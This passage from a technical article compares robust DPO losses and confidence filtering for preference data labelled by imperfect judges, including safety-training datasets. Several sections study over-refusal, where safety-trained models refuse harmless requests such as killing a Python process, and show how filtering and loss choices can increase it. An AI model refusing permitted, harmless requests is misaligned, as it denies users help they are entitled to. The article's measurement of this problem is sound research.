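| 0.3 | 0.85 | 42% | 0.75 | 2.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 48% | 2.00 | 4.90 |

At ε = 0.4, the standard deviation is five times that of plain DPO on the same labels.

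The proof also assumes that m doesn't depend on which labels are wrong. A model that memorises its training data breaks this assumption, and the rDPO loss strengthens the incentive to memorise because it rewards larger margins without limit. On a mislabelled pair, rDPO pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than plain DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on the correct labels to outweigh those pairs, so it is safest in short training runs on many pairs.

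### Which formula a paper or library uses

Some papers print cDPO's formula under rDPO's name. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but writes it with a plus sign instead of a minus sign and leaves out the division by 1 − 2ε. It then describes the method as label smoothing, which is what cDPO does. Anyone who implements rDPO from that paper would get a penalty on the margin where the original has a bonus.

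The same mix-up is possible in software. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, part of the manual for its TRL training library, lists a loss type called "robust", which is the unbiased version. The user enters the flip probability as "label_smoothing", which must be at least 0 and less than 0.5. According to an older version of the manual, *TRL documentation*, setting "label_smoothing" without choosing "robust" gives cDPO.

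A quick check is to compute the loss for one pair with a large margin. With ε = 0.1 and s = 3, cDPO gives 0.35 and rDPO gives −0.33. The cDPO loss is never negative.

### Where cDPO does worse than plain DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both corrections on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to provide the correct labels. They flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 training pairs and trained GPT-2 Large for 1,000 steps. The average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

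They then used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, whose noise rate is unknown, without adding any flips. Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO. This comparison favours rDPO somewhat, because the team tried four values of ε, chose the one that worked best for rDPO (0.1), and reused it for cDPO.

On safety data, the differences can be much larger. Liu and colleagues also trained three bigger models on the original PKU-SafeRLHF labels. These are the unsafe rates according to MD-Judge:

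| Model | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 25.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6% | 37.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 31.8% | 4.5% |

In the flipping experiment with Pythia, MD-Judge also rated more answers unsafe with cDPO than with plain DPO at all four flip rates, but Nemotron rated fewer unsafe with cDPO at three of them.

The margin penalty is a likely reason. These models trained for only one epoch at a low learning rate, so the cap probably had little memorisation to prevent, and the penalty mainly slowed useful learning. cDPO did better in experiments by Xu and colleagues, where the probability of a flip depended on features of the pair. It had a higher win rate than plain DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40% on two general preference datasets.

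### When a few pairs dominate the gradient

cDPO and rDPO apply one formula to every pair. Dr.DPO and CompassDPO give pairs different amounts of influence, and both target pairs with a high loss.

The reason for this lies in a problem that Liu and colleagues call gradient dominance. They define a pair's energy as the squared length of its gradient, which under DPO is proportional to σ(−s)². Suppose that most pairs have reached a margin of m, that a minority share η is at −m, and that the pairs are otherwise equally sensitive to changes in the model. The minority's energy divided by the majority's is then

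[η / (1 − η)] × [σ(m) / σ(−m)]² = [η / (1 − η)] e^(2m)

If the minority is 10% of pairs, it supplies half of the energy when m is 1.1 and 86% when m is 2. However, its influence on the average direction balances that of the other 90% only at m = 2.20, the balance point derived earlier. Below that value, the minority mostly makes each update more erratic.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr.DPO, which uses distributionally robust optimisation, a family of training methods meant to work even when the data differ from what the developer assumed. Liu and colleagues describe Dr.DPO's objective as less sensitive to high-loss parts of the data. Lower sensitivity helps with flipped labels because a model that has learned the right preference has a high loss on pairs that contradict it.

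CompassDPO adds two controls to ordinary DPO. The first, directional control, looks for labels that the model would rather reverse. Each pair's loss becomes

(1 − w) ℓ(s) + w ℓ(−s)

This is cDPO with a separate ε, written w, for each pair, and w is zero for most pairs. Reversing a label lowers the loss by ℓ(s) − ℓ(−s) = −s, so only pairs with negative margins can receive a positive w. Within each batch, the method assigns a positive w to the few pairs with the most negative margins and keeps the average w at or below 0.3. A pair at s = −3 has a gradient weight of 0.95 under plain DPO. That weight falls to 0.45 with w = 0.5, and to −0.05 with w = 1, which nearly removes the pair from training.

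CompassDPO leaves directional control off for the first 30% of training because early margins are a poor guide to whether a label is right. Without this delay, it could do worse than plain DPO. Liu and colleagues also tried placing all the flipped labels in this early period. CompassDPO did worse than it had with scattered flips, but still beat plain DPO.

The second control limits magnitude. It finds the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch, τ, and pulls higher losses towards it:

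(1 − λ) × loss + λτ

The furthest outliers get the largest λ, and the overall strength rises when more of the batch has low or negative margins. If λ reaches 1, τ replaces the pair's loss, and the pair has essentially no influence of its own on training. The two controls add only about 12 seconds to a 47-minute training run for Llama-3-8B.

Magnitude control helped more than directional control when Liu and colleagues tested each alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from limiting outliers rather than identifying wrong labels. Directional control does seem to pick out plausibly mislabeled examples. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B, it gave weight to 1,469 examples, and a separate reward model disagreed with the recorded label on 1,328 of them. The paper doesn't compare this with how often the reward model disagrees with the dataset's labels in general.

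### Why tolerance of flips can't explain all the gains

The next table compares the loss functions in the flipping experiment, using MD-Judge's unsafe rates for Pythia-2.8B. The last column is the improvement over the untrained model with 30% of labels flipped, divided by the improvement with none flipped. IPO is a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 30% flipped | Share of improvement kept |
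|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 60.3% | 71.3% | 15% |
| Plain DPO | 57.1% | 69.1% | 26% |
| IPO | 61.7% | 68.8% | 39% |
| rDPO | 57.8% | 65.7% | 49% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 32.0% | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 22.1% | 85% |

Dr.DPO with 30% of labels flipped produced fewer unsafe answers than plain DPO with none flipped (32.0% against 57.1%). A loss that only undid the harm from flips could at best match plain DPO on the original labels, so Dr.DPO must be changing something else as well. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the unsafe-answer rate by 15 percentage points for Dr.DPO and 12 for plain DPO.

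Random errors in the original labels are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points, because rDPO, which is designed for such errors, did no better than plain DPO on Pythia's original labels. Label errors might still account for part of the gap.

Another possibility is that some losses simply train the model harder. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate, β and single epoch for every method, so plain DPO may have stopped well short of its best result. rDPO's large gains on the three bigger models fit this explanation, because its correction in effect adds a constant upward push on every margin.

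*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* makes a fairer comparison in an experiment on film reviews. It plots reward against KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. Two DPO models that started from data of different quality had similar rewards once their KL divergence passed 10. Plotting unsafe rates against KL divergence for the models above would show whether Dr.DPO and CompassDPO make a model safer for the same amount of change. Until someone does this, a developer should at least tune plain DPO's learning rate and training length before concluding that a robust loss is better.

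### Lower unsafe rates and over-refusal

A model can also score well on these tests by refusing more. MD-Judge and Nemotron check for unsafe content, and the instructions to GPT-4.1 mini list refusal of harmful content among the things to consider. None of the three penalises unnecessary refusals.

An appendix to the CompassDPO paper tests for over-refusal with Llama-3.2-3B on OR-Bench, a benchmark with 1,319 difficult harmless prompts and 655 toxic ones. All the safety-trained models refused many of the harmless prompts. CompassDPO refused more of them than plain DPO did, and Dr.DPO refused more still, so the low unsafe rates of both methods come with some extra over-refusal.

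Liu and colleagues also tried removing high-loss pairs from each batch instead of reducing their influence. Unsafe answers became slightly rarer, but over-refusal rose and scores fell on tests of knowledge and conversation. This suggests that some of the high-loss pairs were useful for training.

Over-refusal in particular could plausibly rise. As a model learns to refuse harmful requests, it may also become more likely to refuse the question about killing a Python process. A correctly labelled pair that favours the answer would then have a negative margin and a high loss. A method that treats high loss as a sign of a bad label would suppress that pair, even though it is one of the few that could correct the model. This risk is greatest in datasets where such pairs are rare.

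### Estimating an error rate for each pair

*ROPO* (2024), which appeared a month after rDPO, was an early attempt to treat pairs individually. It cited studies that found noise rates of 20% to 40% in preference data labelled by people or language models. Its method gives less weight to pairs with uncertain labels and can discard the most uncertain ones. It identifies these pairs without an outside model.

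Two later methods estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. Let p = σ(s) be the trained model's probability for the recorded label. Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) uses the per-pair flip probability ε_x from Xu and colleagues' noise model and minimises

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

A small logistic model predicts ε_x from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model being trained, and their margin. Training alternates between the two models. A pair with an ε_x of 0.5 has no effect on the language model, and a pair with a higher ε_x trains it towards the opposite label.

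Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, link the error rate to whoever supplied the label. If annotator k is right with probability η, the chance that a given label is correct is

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

RE-PO estimates the probability w that a label is correct, then weights the ordinary loss by w and the reversed loss by 1 − w. It updates η, its estimate of an annotator's reliability, to the average w of that annotator's labels. For instance, a label from a 90% reliable annotator gets w = 0.99 if the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, but only w = 0.5 if the model gives it 0.1.

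The two methods are closer than they look. If ε_x = 1 − η, they produce the same gradient. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes towards a recorded label, with an error rate of 0.1 throughout:

| Model's probability for the recorded label | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO and RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
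| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

When the model strongly prefers the response that the label marks as worse, plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO still train it hard towards the label, while FA-DPO and RE-PO nearly ignore the label. Ignoring the label helps if it is wrong but does harm if it is right, so FA-DPO and RE-PO depend on the model having already learned mostly correct preferences.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that depended on features of each pair. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a Pythia-1B model trained with FA-DPO ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly. Accuracy was 54% for ROPO and cDPO, 52% for plain DPO and 48% for rDPO, slightly worse than guessing. The test favored FA-DPO because a logistic model of the same general kind as its estimator generated the flips, although the team let that estimator use only the length features.

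Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to existing methods and raised their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points. Neither paper's main tests concern safety, so it is unknown how either method would affect refusals.

RE-PO also has a weakness when a developer uses only one judge. Its proof that it recovers each annotator's true reliability assumes that the language model already matches the true preferences. A model trained only on one judge's labels learns to match that judge instead, so RE-PO would tend to rate the judge as highly reliable, even where it makes systematic errors. Using labels from several judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

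### Random flips and a real judge's mistakes

Random flips reverse clear comparisons as often as close ones, whereas a real judge usually reverses close ones more often. In this respect, the 30% condition in the CompassDPO experiment is probably harsher than a judge with a 30% noise rate.

Random flips are too mild to stand in for systematic error. Xu and colleagues instead used features of each pair to decide which labels to flip. When they flipped 10% of the labels in HH_Golden, a dataset with very clear preferences, plain DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. The same share of flips in UltraFeedback lowered it only from 67% to 60%, so the effect depends heavily on the dataset.

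The judge that reverses every harmless pair with an alarming word mislabels a tenth of the dataset. rDPO with ε = 0.1 has the right average noise rate, but every label in this group is wrong, so no correct labels in the group can outweigh them. rDPO would therefore train the model toward the wrong responses more strongly than plain DPO would. cDPO would stop once the wrong response was ahead by a margin of 2.20, which limits the harm without reversing it. Dr.DPO and CompassDPO could help only while these pairs still had a high loss. Once the model had learned the judge's rule, their loss would be low, like that of any other well-fitted pairs.

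FA-DPO's structure suits this problem best because ε_x can vary with recognisable features. Its published features wouldn't be enough, since none of them describes the prompt's topic or whether the response contains an apology. A developer could add such features but would also need some trusted labels, because the judge's labels alone can't show whether apologetic responses win because they are better or because the judge is biased.

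A simpler correction uses trusted labels. The developer hand-labels a sample from each category of prompt, such as harmless questions with alarming words, and estimates the judge's error rate ε in each one. The proof for rDPO then applies within a category, as long as errors there are roughly random. If the judge is wrong on nearly every pair in a category, reversing those labels is enough. (Setting ε = 1 in the rDPO formula gives the loss with the label reversed.) If it is wrong about half the time, its labels there carry almost no information, and the formula fails because it divides by 1 − 2ε, which is close to zero. The developer should relabel those pairs with a better judge or leave them out.

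## Confidence filtering

Before DPO training, confidence filtering discards the pairs on which the judge's confidence is below a threshold. This lowers the noise rate if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It also shrinks the dataset and changes the mix of prompts, and in safety training the changed mix can do more harm than the noise did. The corrected losses instead keep every pair and change how much each one counts.

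### Where a confidence figure comes from

A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model judge in several ways:

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the judge gives to "A" or "B" as its verdict | Often too close to 0 or 1 |
| Score gap | Subtract one pointwise score from the other | A gap of 2 means nothing until someone compares it with human labels |
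| Agreement | Count how many repeated calls, or which of the two orders, give the same winner | Coarse, and every call costs money |
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge to write a percentage | May be unrelated to whether the verdict is right |

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence aren't interchangeable, because one can be well calibrated while the other is badly calibrated.

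*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two of the signals, the judge's token probabilities and its stated probabilities, on 490 pairs. When the token probability for response A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. When the stated probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of the time. Averaged over five ranges of confidence, stated probabilities were off by 0.12 and token probabilities by 0.27. Even the stated probabilities were informative only at the extremes. When they averaged 0.69, A won 46% of the time.

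Confidence filtering works only if the judge's confidence tends to be higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct labels from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

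*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured both calibration error and AUROC. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge on MT-Bench, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probabilities (0.15 against 0.24) but also a lower AUROC (0.50 against 0.66). Results on two other datasets were similar. Filtering by that judge's stated confidence would have discarded pairs more or less at random, even though its lower calibration error made it look like the better choice.

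They recommend querying the judge in both orders and averaging the token probabilities. In the earlier example of the Python question, the judge gave the answer a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other. The average is 0.55, so a confidence threshold of 0.6 would discard the pair. For every judge and dataset compared, averaging did better on calibration and AUROC than recording only whether the two orders agreed. It also usually ranked verdicts better than a method that polls five simulated annotators, and it needs only two calls.

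A score gap must be converted before it can be used as a probability. One simple conversion is σ(k × gap), with k fitted to human labels. For example, if people agree with the judge on 88% of the pairs with a gap of 2, k is about 1.

The size of the score gap between two responses is informative. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset 12 times each. They sorted the pairs by the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gave the two responses. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half of the pairs and matched the human label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of the pairs and matched the human label less than half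 the time.

Human labels aren't always available for calibration. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimated it from the judges' comparisons alone. The extended model beat simple averaging on tests of text quality. The parameter tracked how consistent each judge was (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), but a judge can be perfectly consistent and still biased, for example by always favouring apologies.

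### What a rule-based judge offers instead

A rule-based judge can abstain, as Lyu and Rahmani's did on 16 of 481 pairs. Abstention resembles very low confidence, but it isn't a calibrated probability. It shows that the rules don't decide the pair, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong on the pairs they do decide.

The keyword judge abstains on many pairs that a person would find easy, because the refusal uses words that aren't on its list. On the pairs it does label, the noise rate may be 3% or 17%, depending on how accurate the prompt labels are, but the judge's output looks the same either way. The judge also has no confidence threshold to raise if 17% is too high.

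A developer can estimate confidence in each rule by having annotators check a sample of its labels. If they agree with 47 of 50, the rule's labels get a confidence of 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.03. The developer can then drop the labels from unreliable rules. *Users as Annotators* (2025) similarly estimated how attentive each user was and kept labels from the top 80%, which raised average reward scores by more than 10% and the win rate by roughly 5%.

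If a language model fills in the fields that the rules use, its probabilities for those fields can also serve as confidence scores. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, for example, keep the probability of each yes-or-no proposition. A low probability on the field that decided the verdict is a reason to discard the pair. These probabilities need calibration too, and they don't show whether a rule is badly written.

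### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a calibrated judge labels 1,000 pairs, 200 at each of five confidence levels: 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The share of wrong labels falls from 45% at the lowest level to 5% at the highest, and the noise rate of the whole dataset is 25%. Raising the confidence threshold first removes the labels most likely to be wrong.

A rough measure of the usefulness of N pairs with noise rate ε is √N(1 − 2ε). The factor 1 − 2ε accounts for how label noise weakens the average update at the first training step, and √N accounts for the greater random variation in a smaller dataset. The last column assumes instead that the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs at every confidence level.

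| Threshold | Pairs kept | Noise rate | √N(1 − 2ε) | √N(1 − 2ε) if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 25% | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 20% | 17.0 | 14.1 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 15% | 17.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 10% | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 5% | 12.7 | 7.1 |

A moderate confidence threshold works best. The gain is modest, since the 600 pairs with confidence above 0.7 are about as useful as 1,180 unfiltered pairs. A threshold of 0.9 gives the cleanest labels but the worst result. If the label errors are random, filtering at any threshold makes the result worse.

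A pair with confidence c pushes the model in the right direction with an average strength proportional to 2c − 1. As a rule of thumb, the measure implies that a pair is worth keeping if its 2c − 1 is more than about half the average for the other pairs kept. Among the top 600 pairs the average is 0.7, so the cutoff is 2c − 1 = 0.35, or c ≈ 0.68. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and any maximum, the best share to keep is two-thirds.

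The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The judge is calibrated, and its errors are independent of each other.
- Every correctly labelled pair teaches the model the same amount.
- The developer doesn't replace the discarded pairs.
- The first training step is a fair guide to the whole run.

The second assumption is the weakest for safety data, because a pair about a borderline request may teach the model something that no other pair does. The third depends on the budget. Stricter filtering looks better if the limit is training time rather than the number of labelled pairs. A dataset of 1,000 pairs with 5% noise scores 28.5, but the developer would have to label 5,000 pairs to get those 1,000.

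### The experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler

The fullest controlled test of filtering is now more than two years old. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful answers in dialogue. A larger model with 11 billion parameters served as the "gold" reward model, whose scores defined the correct label for every pair. The team then added errors of three kinds, at rates from 5% to 50%:

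- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the gold scores. A larger γ means more errors, and close pairs always have the most.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score and then picks the higher one, which also mainly affects close pairs.

Each trained model's win rate was how often the gold reward model preferred its output to that of the starting model. More noise always lowered the win rate. An extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered it by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model worse than it had been at the start.

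The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate, although none of them was systematic. At least for these tasks, this counts against the expectation that errors on close pairs do less damage than random flips.

Raising β or the dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off at each training step) strengthened regularisation but didn't improve the results, and sometimes made them worse.

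Filtering helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues computed confidence as σ(gap), discarded pairs below a threshold and didn't replace them. Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold removed almost 20% of the data, much as in the worked example. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs, but the win rate improved for both kinds of noise, at every noise rate and on both tasks. Filtering didn't help against random noise, because the noise rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and hurt performance throughout.

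The gains held even when the confidence figures were badly calibrated. Under stochastic noise, σ(gap) equals the true chance of a correct label only when γ = 1, which in these datasets corresponds to a noise rate between 20% and 30%. Filtering at 0.8 also helped at noise rates far outside that range, because pairs with higher confidence still had fewer errors.

The main weakness is that the confidence came from the gold reward model, which no real labeller has. A developer with access to the gold scores could correct every label. The experiment tests filtering with a confidence signal that ranks pairs perfectly by difficulty, and a real judge's confidence will do worse. The gold reward model also defined the correct labels and evaluated the results, so the experiment could not reveal a bias in that model.

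### Filtering with a real labeller's confidence

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used confidence that a developer could obtain in practice. They trained a small model on 30% of a human-labelled dataset to score responses, then used it to label the remaining pairs. The small models had 125 million (OPT) or 500 million (Qwen2.5) parameters and agreed with the human labels on only about 63% to 69% of pairs.

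Their method, CW-PO, keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by a weight:

C = 2[σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) − 0.5]

If σ(gap) is the small model's confidence c, the weight is 2c − 1. A pair with a confidence of 0.5 gets a weight of 0, one at 0.75 gets 0.5, and one at 0.95 gets 0.9. Under the assumptions of the worked example, this is the best possible weighting and would raise the signal measure to 18.2, compared with 17.1 for the best threshold.

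The table shows results on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which a reward model scored the trained model's response above the pre-DPO model's.

| Training data | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Small model's labels, all pairs | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Top 75% by confidence | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Top 50% | 67.9 | 68.4 |
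| Top 40% | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Top 30% | 72.3 | 70.6 |
| All pairs, weighted by confidence | 72.9 | 72.0 |

Training on the most confident 30% of pairs beat training on all of them by about 4 to 5 points. This filter is stricter than keeping two-thirds, the share implied by the signal measure, so confident pairs may be more useful for reasons besides lower noise, such as a bigger difference in quality between the responses. The best cutoff varied by dataset, and making it stricter eventually hurt results.

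Weighting removes the need to choose a cutoff. On the harmlessness data, it beat the top 30% by only 0.6 and 1.4 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. The largest gain, 12 points, was for the Qwen model on the helpfulness data. Using c itself as the weight, which still gives a coin-flip label half weight, lowered the Qwen models' average across three datasets from 72.7% to 69.4%.

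The comparison with human labels is less convincing. The models in each row were first fine-tuned on the responses their own labeller chose, so the human-label runs had a different starting point. On the combined helpful and harmless data, the paper reports two scores for human labels with OPT-1.3B, 64.4% and 71.5%. Confidence weighting scores 69.9%, which is well above the first but below the second. All the evaluations depend on a reward model, which may favour some of the same surface features as the small labeller.

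Lin and colleagues got a similar result with a different source of confidence and a different evaluator. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on the full dataset, ranked the pairs by that model's margins, and trained again on those with the largest absolute margins. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 58.8% with all the data to 68.2% with the top 60% on harmlessness prompts, and from 74.8% to 79.1% on helpfulness prompts. They reported the best result from several cutoffs, which somewhat overstates the filter's benefit. In their reinforcement learning experiments, performance usually peaked when they kept 50% to 60% of the pairs.

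### Score-gap filters in safety training

Recent safety projects mostly filter by gaps in scores, not by probabilities. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a short prefix that makes an existing model safer without changing its weights. For each prompt, the chosen response came from a safer model and the rejected one from the model they wanted to fix. An automatic scorer S, for which a higher score means more risk, then had to confirm the choice in two ways:

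|S(rejected) − S(chosen)| > τ_margin

S(chosen) < τ_winner

The margin filter removes pairs whose responses are about equally risky. The acceptable-winner filter removes pairs in which even the better response is unsafe, so that DPO doesn't train the model toward it. For toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, the minimum margin was 0.3 and the maximum score for the chosen response was 0.5. If the rejected response scores 0.95 and the chosen one 0.6, the pair passes the first filter but fails the second.

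Because the first formula uses the absolute value of the score difference, it can let through pairs whose labels are reversed. For example, a pair passes both filters if the chosen response scores 0.45 and the rejected one 0.10. A developer who copies the method should require S(rejected) − S(chosen) to exceed the margin.

For harmful requests, Arif and colleagues filtered pairs with a classifier instead of a score. They kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3 rated the safer model's response safe and the other unsafe. They later used the same classifier to measure how often attacks on the trained model succeeded, so its blind spots would affect both the filter and the test.

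Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, widened the gap by choosing the pairs themselves. For a family of Japanese language models released this year, they sampled four responses to each prompt, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the best with the worst. They used different judge prompts and thresholds for the two kinds of data:

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
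| Best response must score | Above 6 | Above 3 |
| Minimum gap | 2 | 1 |

They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which limits any preference for length. Swapping the order of the responses would have no effect because the judge scores each one separately.

A minimum gap of 1 on a whole-number scale excludes only ties, so the safety filter is fairly weak. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses also tends to select the judge's errors. If four responses are equally safe and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the expected difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 1 point, which is enough to pass the filter. Scoring the two selected responses again would expose many of these pairs, because chance differences tend to shrink on rescoring.

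Only 1,193 (0.8%) of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model came from the dedicated safety source. Changing the safety threshold could therefore noticeably alter what the model learns about refusals while barely changing the size of the dataset.

### Confident errors survive

All the methods so far remove pairs on which the judge has low confidence, so they can miss systematic errors that it makes confidently. In the earlier example where an apology made the refusal win in both orders, the judge's average probability for the refusal is 0.77, so the wrong label passes a threshold of 0.7.

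Filtering can even make systematic errors more common. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs in the worked example involve harmless questions with alarming words, and the judge wrongly prefers the refusal in all of them with 0.95 confidence. For the other 900 pairs, the judge's confidence is calibrated and evenly spread as before.

| Threshold | Pairs kept | Share that are harmless questions with reversed labels | Overall noise rate |
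|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 820 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 640 | 16% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 460 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 280 | 36% | 39% |

Confidence filtering removes none of the reversed labels, so their share of the dataset more than triples. The overall noise rate is lowest at a threshold of 0.7, but a model trained on the remaining pairs would be pushed more strongly towards over-refusal than one trained on the full dataset. Weighting by confidence has the same flaw, since it gives the pairs with reversed labels a weight of 0.9.

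A calibration check can catch this. Only 171 of the 280 pairs at the top confidence level have correct labels, so a hand-labelled sample of those pairs would show about 61% accuracy, compared with the judge's confidence of 95%.

A second labeller can also help if it makes different errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored public DPO datasets with an independent reward model, which disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories. Removing the pairs on which two labellers disagree can catch confident errors that a filter on one judge's confidence would miss, but it won't catch a bias that both labellers share, such as a preference for apologies.

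### Borderline requests disappear first

Discarding the lowest-confidence pairs removes some kinds of data more than others. Some of these pairs contain near-identical responses, which are usually no loss. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar refusals can make a model refuse less, so discarding those is useful. Other low-confidence pairs involve requests that are hard to classify, which determine where the model draws the line between refusing and answering.

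A judge might be 0.95 confident that a model should refuse to help kill a person, and 0.6 confident that it should explain how to kill a Python process. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first preference pair and drops the second. The trained model then learns to refuse requests about killing without seeing the counterexamples, so it may refuse harmless requests more often even though filtering has reduced the label noise.

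Safety scores make the problem worse. Answering the Python question and refusing it are both safe, so a risk scorer gives both responses a score near zero and the margin filter discards the pair. This happens even when the scorer is perfectly accurate and the case is clear. A filter based only on risk therefore removes nearly every pair that could teach the model not to over-refuse. Harmless prompts need a helpfulness score, which is low for a needless refusal. LLM-jp-4 scored most of its data this way, but scored its dedicated safety prompts only for safety.

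The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' CompassDPO study, where removing high-loss pairs increased over-refusal. They filtered by the trained model's loss rather than a judge's confidence, so the parallel is imperfect. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues more generally that pairs with a small difference in quality are worth keeping if the training method suits them.

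### Separate thresholds and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to set a threshold for each category of prompt. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs about harmless questions with alarming words, half at a confidence of 0.55 and half at 0.65. A global threshold of 0.7 removes all of them. A threshold of 0.6 for this category keeps the 50 pairs at 0.65, which score 2.1 on the signal measure from the worked example, barely more than the 2.0 for all 100 unfiltered. If people relabelled all 100 with a 5% error rate, the score would rise to 9.0, so these low-confidence pairs are a good place to spend a small budget for human labels.

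The evidence for separate thresholds is indirect. Lin and colleagues kept the original ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data when they filtered for their reinforcement learning runs, which amounts to a separate cutoff for each. As long as they kept more than half of the pairs, they saw no significant shift towards either goal. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues also used separate thresholds. Neither team reports comparing separate thresholds with a single one. Keeping the ratio fixed also doesn't prevent the filter from removing borderline requests within either group.

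A developer with some human labels can set each threshold to meet a target noise rate. Badshah and colleagues give a simple rule for this. For a target of α, choose the loosest threshold at which

number of errors ≤ α × (number of pairs kept) − 1

on the human-labelled set. With a target of 10%, a threshold that keeps 100 labelled pairs may let through at most 9 errors, and one that keeps 200 may let through 19. If no threshold qualifies, the judge should abstain on everything. The subtraction of 1 allows for the uncertainty of a finite sample, and the rule guarantees an average error rate of at most α on new pairs drawn from the same source. In their tests with a 10% target, the actual rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

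The guarantee covers the average error over all pairs, so one category can still far exceed the target. For example, a filtered set of 800 harmful prompts with 2.5% errors and 200 harmless ones with 40% errors meets the 10% target exactly. Applying the rule to each category separately avoids this, but each category then needs its own labelled set. For a 10% target, the rule requires at least 10 labelled pairs above the threshold even if the judge gets all of them right, and in practice it requires many more.

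Before training, a developer can check the filter without human labels by counting how many pairs in each category pass it, and in how many of those the refusal is the rejected response. If the second count is close to zero for harmless prompts, the threshold for those prompts is too high, whatever the overall noise rate.

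## One set of pairs labelled by rules and by a language model

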